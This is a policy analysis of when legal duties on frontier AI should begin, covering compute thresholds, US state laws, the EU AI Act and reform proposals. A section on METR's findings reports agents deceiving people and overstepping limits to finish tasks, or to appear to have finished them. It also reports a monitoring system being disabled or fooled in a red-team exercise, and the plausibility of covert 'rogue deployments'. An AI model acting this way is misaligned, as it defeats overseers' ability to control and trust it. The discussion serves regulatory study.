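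### Gaps in the rules on internal use

In their January 2026 study, Kwon and Casper compared the AI Act and its Code of Practice with SB 53, the RAISE Act and the proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. They examined whether each text covers systems used only within a company, whether its assessments can keep up with changes to those systems, and how regulators would learn about them. The study analyses legal texts and does not measure compliance. At the time, SB 53 had only just taken effect, and Illinois had not yet passed its law.

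They found gaps in scope in all four frameworks. The clearest example is the federal bill, which covers anyone who develops advanced AI for use in interstate or foreign commerce and would require them to hand over code, training data and weights on request. But its ban on deployment without compliance applies only when a system leaves the developer's custody, so a company could refuse to cooperate over an internal system without facing that sanction.

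Kwon and Casper fairly criticise the California and New York laws for leaving "extensively" undefined in the rule on internal use, but the word matters less than they suggest. It appears only in the requirement to describe how a company reviews its assessments before making certain decisions. The duties to address catastrophic risk from internal use and to send summaries to the state are not limited to extensive use.

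A quarterly summary may also describe a system that has already changed, because employees can adapt one internal system into several versions or connect it to other agents. Like the EU's Code of Practice, the state laws let companies decide which changes are substantial enough to require a new disclosure.

The third gap is that other regulators, like the AI Office, may lack the power to demand the facts that would show a company is covered. New York's registration rule partly solves this problem by making large developers identify themselves, but the authorities still would not learn which internal models those developers had. California has no equivalent rule.

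Kwon and Casper offer three explanations for these gaps: the line between research and everyday use is blurred, companies have legitimate trade secrets to protect, and competition rewards speed, which discourages precautions such as keeping a powerful model on computers with no internet connection.

Kwon and Casper's own comparison of AI with other industries shows that confidentiality is the weakest of these explanations. American nuclear inspectors work on site, and drug companies submit trial plans and results before their products reach patients. These regulators handle sensitive information without making all of it public. Illinois's audits apply a limited version of this approach to AI and partly address Kwon and Casper's criticism that neither California nor New York provides for independent verification.

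### Computation thresholds after Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect, added that many used far fewer, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports, citing a clarification on social media, that the count includes reinforcement learning. It is therefore broadly comparable with SB 53's count.

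These models would not be frontier models under any of the three state laws. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on the same post, noted that "most" does not rule out Anthropic's largest models having exceeded the threshold. If even one did, Anthropic is a frontier developer and must have a framework. But the framework, incident reports and internal-use summaries only have to cover its frontier models. California encourages companies to report incidents involving other models but does not require it.

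A company could therefore build an internal research agent with 8 × 10^25 operations without having to give California any information about it, even if the agent outperformed an older model that used 2 × 10^26. The agent would exceed the AI Act's lower threshold, but the company could still dispute whether internal use triggered any duties.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, includes charts with results for three unreleased internal models from August, September and November, according to 机器之心. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released. Whether SB 53 covers these three models depends on how much computation was used to train them, not on their scores.

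Earlier forecasts raised the opposite concern, that thresholds would cover too many models. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, estimated that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. The research group Epoch AI warned that regulators would have to handle many models or raise their thresholds over time. Those forecasts may still prove right about the number of models. But Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, so a fixed threshold can miss capable models even as it covers more models.

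Computation still has advantages as a trigger. A developer can estimate it before training, when there are no test results, and an outsider can check it against records of chip use. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argued for updating thresholds and combining them with other measures as the technology changed. Kwon and Casper suggest looking at what a system does, such as whether the company relies on its work or gives it access to sensitive infrastructure. This approach would suit internal use better, but regulators would have to trust the company's description. They also mention a limit on the total computation used to run a model, which would be easier to verify but might not track risk closely.

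By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. It must consider whether companies can tell before training that the law will apply, and whether outsiders can verify this. The legislature would have to adopt any change. Lowering the threshold for frontier models would probably add more models than companies, since the duties on internal use would still apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

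### Comparison of the laws

The table includes the AI Act and the revoked federal order for comparison. The duties under the state laws are for frontier models trained using more than 10^26 operations.

| Law | Main trigger | Training | Internal use | Research exemption | Who receives the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Placing a general-purpose model on the market | Disputed; the Commission applies some duties to models intended for release | Disputed; the Commission includes some essential uses and uses that affect rights | Scientific research and work before release | AI Office |
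| California, SB 53 | Computation, with most duties limited by revenue | Covered by the framework, but no approval needed | Framework and regular summaries | None | Office of Emergency Services; the public for frameworks and release reports |
| New York, RAISE Act, from 2027 | Computation and revenue; registration to develop, deploy or operate in the state | Registration and framework | Framework and regular summaries | Academic research at the state's accredited universities, and Empire AI | Office within the Department of Financial Services; the public for frameworks and release reports |
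| Illinois, from 2027, with framework and audits from 2028 | Computation and revenue; registration to develop, deploy or operate in the state | Registration, then framework and audit | Regular summaries, then framework and audit | None | Emergency management agency and attorney general; the public for frameworks, release reports and redacted audits |
| China, Interim Measures | Offering a generative AI service to the public | Data rules for providers of public services | Outside the Measures | Research, development and use without a public service | Cyberspace authorities, for services that can influence public opinion |
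| US order of 2023, revoked in 2025 | Conducting or planning a training run above 10^26 operations | Reports on training, security and tests | No separate duty | None | Federal government |

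## Whether legal duties should begin during training

California already requires large developers to manage the risks of models they use only in-house, and New York and Illinois will add similar duties from 2027. The EU could do the same, either by clarifying how the AI Act applies before release or by amending it. Supporters of earlier duties want them to begin when a company starts training a frontier model or gives staff access to it. Opponents want duties to begin at release, or think current law already influences development enough.

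### Harm before release

A thief who copies a model's weights can run the model without its developer's safeguards, even if the developer never sells it. Companies have a commercial reason to prevent such theft, and some go further than the law requires. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the main reasons were to secure the weights and to improve alignment, or getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend.

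But a company's own losses are only part of the damage. If someone used a stolen model to attack hospitals, the hospitals and their patients would suffer most of the harm, so a company that considers only its own interests will probably spend too little on security. A competitor could also decide that a six-week delay is too long.

Accidents in testing can harm outsiders too, as the 2026 breaches showed. The AI Act's rules on systemic risk cover loss of control and offensive hacking, as Fortune (2026) noted when enforcement began. But those rules may not apply to a model that is still being tested, and criminal and civil law mostly apply after the harm has occurred.

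The most disputed danger comes from models that help to build their successors. Pistillo summarises the concern as explosive growth in capabilities once AI systems do much of the work of designing and training new ones. Charlotte Stix and colleagues examine this in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on internal deployment. They sort internal uses by who has access and how independently the system works, and note that greater autonomy speeds up the work but reduces human oversight. Their main scenarios include a system with unintended goals gaining influence over the development of later systems, and a company accumulating great power without outsiders noticing.

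Stix and colleagues reached these conclusions by reviewing existing laws, comparing AI with other industries and reasoning through scenarios. They explain how harm could happen but do not measure how likely it is.

Sceptics can reply that the law should wait for evidence, and in May 2026 Pistillo still considered it infeasible to automate AI research fully. But AI companies are preparing for the possibility. Pistillo quotes company policies that call for testing whether a model could replace an entry-level remote researcher or make AI progress much faster than its historical rate. The Code of Practice also lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. If legal duties began only when a successor model went on sale, the model that built it might have finished that work months earlier.

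### A reason to keep the strongest models private

If duties begin at release, a company can postpone them by keeping a model in-house. The incentive to do this is weak for most models, because the company earns nothing from customers until they have access, and a rival may release something better in the meantime. The incentive is stronger for a model that is mainly valuable for building the next one, since the company can benefit from it without selling it.

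This argument rests on incentives, not on a documented case of a company withholding a model to avoid the AI Act. Companies also hold models back for good reasons. *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. The law shouldn't discourage such pauses, but they leave the strongest models without a general release, and a law based on release has least effect on those models.

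If legal duties began when a developer first used a model internally, developers would gain less by keeping models secret. The duties could differ before and after release, because release lets millions of strangers try to misuse the model.

### Evidence from inside four companies

Outsiders rarely see how companies use their unreleased models. METR, one of the two organisations that later analysed the Hugging Face breach, tried to find out for its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information about how staff used them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the methods and results.

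METR measured what the agents could do by combining the companies' information with six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, including hacking METR's own infrastructure. Agents completed some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary.

METR also collected incidents from public reports, private disclosures by the companies and its own tests. Agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish hard tasks, or to appear to have finished them. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power.

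To test Anthropic's safeguards, a METR researcher spent weeks inside the company acting as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the monitoring software with modest effort. But the researcher could plan in private, whereas companies can read much of an agent's reasoning. METR believes monitors with access to the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost immediately.

METR concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or protected it from a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

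These findings support earlier duties, because the risk METR describes exists before any customer has access. For risks from misaligned models, METR also considers periodically assessing a whole company much more promising than assessing one model at its public release. Opponents can point out that the companies cooperated without a legal duty and that METR found the danger still limited. However, METR relied on the companies for much of its evidence and could not compel them to provide more. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second exercise, from August to October 2026, but any company could refuse to take part in a third.

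### Freedom of science

Article 13 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights provides that scientific research "shall be free of constraint". Opponents of legal duties during training can argue that having to assess or report an experiment before it has produced anything interferes with this freedom, and that officials are poorly placed to judge which experiments are worth the risk.

Under Article 52 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, legislators may limit the freedom of scientific research in Article 13 by law if they respect its essence and the limit is necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim. EU law on animal experiments already requires researchers to get a project approved before they start. It is unsettled how far a company training a commercial model can rely on Article 13, although it could also invoke the Charter's freedom to conduct a business.

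Whether a legal duty should begin during training depends largely on how much it interferes with research. A company that notifies the AI Office of a training run can still choose its methods and publish its results. An order to stop the run interferes far more, so a court would expect clear evidence of danger and a quick way to appeal.

### Burdens on universities and small firms

Academics already have trouble with the AI Act when they publish models. If its duties began during training, they might need legal advice before an experiment as well as after it. Small firms, which have fewer lawyers, would face the same problem.

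A computation threshold would spare most of them. The university group in Ghent, whose run used 1.26 × 10^23 operations, would need about 80 times as much computation to reach 10^25. At the chip speed in the earlier example, a run that large would take about 6.9 million chip-hours and cost about $14 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. An organisation that can pay for such a run can afford to notify the AI Office, though it might struggle to pay for outside evaluators.

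The threshold would not spare every research group from legal duties during training. A public consortium might train a very large model for particle physics, and cheaper chips will bring more groups within reach of 10^25 floating-point operations. Legislators could exempt universities, as New York does, but would then have to stop companies from moving risky work into joint projects with universities.

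### The AI Act's basis in the internal market

The EU can legislate only where its treaties give it power. The AI Act rests mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU harmonise national laws to improve the internal market. In 2000 the Court of Justice annulled a directive on tobacco advertising because this power is not a general licence to regulate. A company could argue that a model it trains and uses in-house is not traded, so duties during training would not improve the internal market.

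Other EU laws based on Article 114 weaken this objection. Under the chemicals regulation REACH, a manufacturer generally has to register a substance once it makes a tonne a year, even if it sells none. The directive on animal experiments was adopted under Article 114 because differing national rules affected competition between laboratories. To justify early duties for AI in the same way, legislators would have to show that national rules on training differ or are likely to. That would be easy if several member states were preparing their own laws. Without such evidence, a company that never sells anything would have a serious case against the duties.

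### Research moving abroad

A company may train its models elsewhere if Europe makes training slower or more expensive. Europe would then lose jobs and expertise, and its officials might know even less about the work.

Whether companies could avoid a duty by training abroad depends on what triggers it. If a law applied to training runs in the EU, a company could avoid it by renting chips in another country. A condition on selling in the EU would be harder to avoid, since it could require evidence of how the company managed risks during training, wherever that took place. It would also reach more of the largest frontier developers, since most are American and already train outside the EU. But it would not apply to a company that keeps its model in-house abroad.

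International rules would reduce companies' incentive to move to another country. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body. But a joint call creates no duties, and a company could still move to a country that did not join.

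### Checking compliance inside a laboratory

Some early duties are easy to check. Records of chip use can show whether a company should have notified the AI Office of a training run. It is much harder to tell whether a company took its risk assessment seriously, or whether staff ignored a worrying result.

METR's work at Anthropic suggests that a skilled outsider with weeks of access to internal systems can find real weaknesses. With its current staff, the AI Office could conduct such reviews at only a few companies at once.

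Access may also not be enough. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that safety claims contain judgements that companies present as technical results. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse dangerous requests. When the model refused a task during a test of its abilities, OpenAI assumed that it could have done the task and counted the refusal as a success. This was a cautious choice, but another company might count refusals as failures and report a less capable model. Lena proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points at which companies make such choices. Companies would have to explain each choice but could still decide for themselves.

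These difficulties favour simple duties, such as notification, incident reporting and record-keeping, over broad requirements to be careful. The same difficulties exist after release, so they are not in themselves a reason to delay legal duties until then.

### Whether existing duties reach back far enough

Opponents of new legislation can argue that it would mostly repeat the duties the Commission already applies before release and the promises companies make under the Code of Practice.

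Borak (2026), in *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI*, reports that Google DeepMind and Anthropic favour safety practices that developers create alongside government oversight, because such practices can change as quickly as the technology. Detailed legislation could be out of date by the time it took effect.

The existing duties work best for a company that has signed the Code, intends to release its model and accepts the Commission's interpretation. A company that never plans a release may have no duties under the Act. Penalties at release come too late for some harms, such as the theft of model weights, which a fine cannot reverse. So even if the Commission is right about the law, there is a case for writing its interpretation into the Act.

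### The comparison with genetic engineering

EU law already regulates some hazardous research from the moment it starts. Directive 2009/41/EC covers the contained use of genetically modified micro-organisms, such as bacteria and viruses. It applies to research and industrial production by universities and companies, whether or not they sell anything.

A laboratory must assess the work and put it in one of four classes, which determine the containment measures and the role of the authorities:

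- For class 1, with no or negligible risk, the laboratory notifies the authority before it first uses the premises and then keeps records of its assessments.
- For class 2, with low risk, it notifies the authority of the work. It can normally start after 45 days, or at once if the premises already qualify.
- For classes 3 and 4, with moderate and high risk, it needs written consent. The authority has 45 days to decide if it has already approved the premises for such work, and otherwise 90.

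The laboratory must report accidents immediately, and the authorities inspect it. If a containment failure could seriously endanger people outside, there must be an emergency plan before work begins.

Under a similar law for AI, OpenAI would have had to describe its containment measures before testing how well its models could hack. It might also have had to report in late May, when agents first reached the internet. That was about seven weeks before Hugging Face announced the breach. The company could not have avoided these duties by calling its work research or keeping the model in-house.

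The comparison with biological research fails in several respects. Biologists can usually classify an experiment in advance from what they know about the organism and the inserted genes, whereas a developer often learns what a model can do only by training and testing it. A single classification at the start of training could therefore be badly wrong. Biological risk classes also rest on long experience with known pathogens, and AI has no equivalent.

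Containment also differs because a capable AI agent may study its barriers and plan a way through, whereas a virus can escape through a faulty filter but cannot plan to. A developer that cuts the agent off from every network gives up some of its usefulness. A biological project also has a fairly clear beginning, while a frontier company may change a model every day. If a new version needed consent and the authority took 90 days to decide, the wait would be as long as the entire training run in the earlier example.

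The directive also has a different legal basis, the EU's power to protect the environment, which would be poorly suited to an AI law. Its most useful principle for AI is therefore that duties can follow from a hazardous activity and increase with the risk. An AI law would need to replace the directive's four classes and fixed waiting times.

### Commission guidance and amendments to the Act

The quickest reform would be for the Commission to revise its guidelines. It could state that building a successor is essential to a product the company plans to sell, and that staff put a system into service once they rely on its work. This would take the Commission little effort. Companies that accepted the interpretation would have to assess more models and send the AI Office more Model Reports. But the courts could still reject the interpretation.

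Legislators could remove that doubt by extending Article 2(1)(a) to providers that put general-purpose models into service. They would also have to change the definitions of "provider" and "putting into service", and the research exception in Article 3(63). If they amended only Article 3(63), an unreleased model could count as a general-purpose model, but its developer might still not count as a provider.

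With all these changes, the duties for models would apply to the coding agent in Paris whether or not its work was essential to a product. They would begin when a model was first used internally, not during training, and would still not cover an agent that staff used only in California. Legislators could limit the change to models with systemic risk. Otherwise, the Ghent group might have to produce documentation for a model that only its own members used, if it could not rely on the scientific research exclusion. The AI Omnibus took about eight months from proposal to entry into force, but a dispute over research could make these changes take longer.

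A third option is to limit the research exclusions by computation or capability. For example, Articles 2(6) and 2(8) could stop applying to training runs above 10^25 operations. But a company that has not released its model may not yet count as the model's provider, so legislators would also have to add a duty that begins with training, as California did when it defined a frontier developer.

A capability limit would identify dangerous models more directly than a computation limit, but it could apply only once there were test results. A law could use both, requiring notice before training that exceeds the computation limit and imposing stricter duties later based on test results. Large scientific projects would lose some of their present protection. Companies would also have a reason not to look too hard for dangerous abilities unless the law required the tests.

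### Hungary's proposal for safety teams

In October 2026 Hungary published an informal discussion paper proposing a Frontier AI Safety Team of EU experts. The experts would join development and testing, assess risks and, if necessary, slow or stop the development of models they considered dangerous. Zoltán Tanács, Hungary's minister for science and technology, defended the idea before a meeting of EU ministers on 1 December (Bede, 2026, *Tanács Zoltán*). He argued that voluntary commitments by companies are not enough, and that European countries would be more effective acting together than separately.

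The proposal would help most with visibility. Experts who worked alongside staff could notice an ignored alert or an unrecorded use of a model, neither of which would appear in a report. They could also act before a breach. The AI Office can already evaluate models, but that is not the same as a permanent presence in a laboratory, and a power to stop training would almost certainly require legislation.

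Staffing would be difficult. Placing four experts at each of ten laboratories would take 40 people, more than the whole AI Office unit that evaluates models. They would need skills that the laboratories pay very high salaries for, and they might hope to work there later.

A laboratory's location is a greater obstacle to inspection. EU officials cannot enter an office in San Francisco without the company's consent or an agreement with the United States. The EU could make access a condition of selling models in Europe. That would give OpenAI or Google a reason to consent, but it would not affect a laboratory with no products.

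A stop order would also cost money. Halting the earlier example's run on 5,800 chips for 30 days would leave about 4.2 million chip-hours unused, worth $8.4 million at $2 an hour, unless the company found other work for the chips. Interrupting the largest runs would cost more. The law would therefore need to specify what evidence justifies a stop, who decides, and how soon a court can review the decision.

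### Amodei's outline for legislation

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes American legislation for companies at or near the frontier. As Parekh summarises it, companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally. The government or licensed testers would examine models and could block internal training as well as release. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to employees', an arrangement based on bank supervision.

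A company would also have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. Amodei suggests the wait could be 60 to 90 days. Capability thresholds would block training or deployment if safety and security had not kept up. States could pass stricter laws in most areas.

The November outline goes much further than the draft bill Anthropic showed lawmakers in October. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026), that bill would have let the government block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Officials would struggle to prove an imminent risk while a model was still in training. The outline would let them act earlier, but its effect would depend on thresholds that legislators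 have not yet defined.

Anthropic has begun to apply some of these ideas voluntarily. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research on making later models more capable, though safety research may continue. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time.

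Critics find a 14-day wait far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) supposes that six more generations of models might come between the start of rapid self-improvement and a critical level of capability. Then 14-day waits would add at most 84 days in total. The proposed legal wait would add 360 to 540 days, if companies could not use the time to make progress in other ways.

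In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) welcomes the outline but expects that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The United States' lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland thinks an international agreement is probably necessary and wants to pause AI research while governments negotiate one. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. This dispute concerns how much to slow development, but a duty to give notice of training or assess it could be useful at any pace.

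Karpf (2026) responded to Amodei's first essay in September with *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, which objected that companies cannot be trusted to restrain their own industry. Amodei had compared independent monitoring by METR to bank supervision, but Karpf pointed out that bank supervisors have influence because governments can impose serious penalties. The November outline partly addresses this objection by proposing a power to block training. Until Congress passes such a law, Anthropic's evaluators depend on Anthropic's continued cooperation.

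| Proposal | When duties would begin | Main cost | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission guidance | At internal use in the EU that is essential to a product or affects rights | More assessments and Model Reports | Courts could reject the interpretation |
| Amending Articles 2 and 3 | At internal use in the EU | Legislation, and paperwork for universities unless it exempts smaller models | Does not cover training or use outside the EU |
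| Limiting the exclusions by computation or capability | During training, if legislators add a new duty | Less protection for large scientific projects | Computation can miss capable models, and test results come late |
| Hungary's safety teams | During development and testing | Scarce experts and possible delays to training | No authority over premises outside the EU |
| Amodei's outline | When training or internal use starts | Evaluators, audits and a wait of 60 to 90 days | Needs an act of Congress and agreed thresholds |

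### Whether early duties would entrench large companies

Large companies can spread the cost of lawyers, auditors and evaluators over much higher revenues. They may also influence the rules. If regulators adopted the procedures that Anthropic or Google already follows, competitors would have to copy them, even if another method worked as well. Some people are suspicious of Amodei's proposals because he leads Anthropic. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals were poorly received outside the company. The September essay had a more mixed reception. Parekh reports that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft quickly supported it, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed.

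The objection applies to some duties more than others. Embedded evaluators and annual audits have large fixed costs, which would burden the smallest frontier company most. A licence to train would be worse for newcomers, because they would need official approval before they had any revenue. Giving notice of a training run would cost almost nothing by comparison.

A waiting period could even help smaller competitors. According to Lotz, Amodei writes that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a 90-day wait could use up most of a leader's advantage. A company well behind the frontier would not have to wait. It would lose this benefit once it reached the frontier, and a poorly chosen threshold could discourage it from catching up.

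Legislators could reduce the risk of entrenching established companies by keeping early duties simple for companies that have just crossed a threshold and by paying for evaluators through a levy based on revenue. Exempting small companies altogether would be harder to justify, because a laboratory with no revenue could still train a highly capable model.
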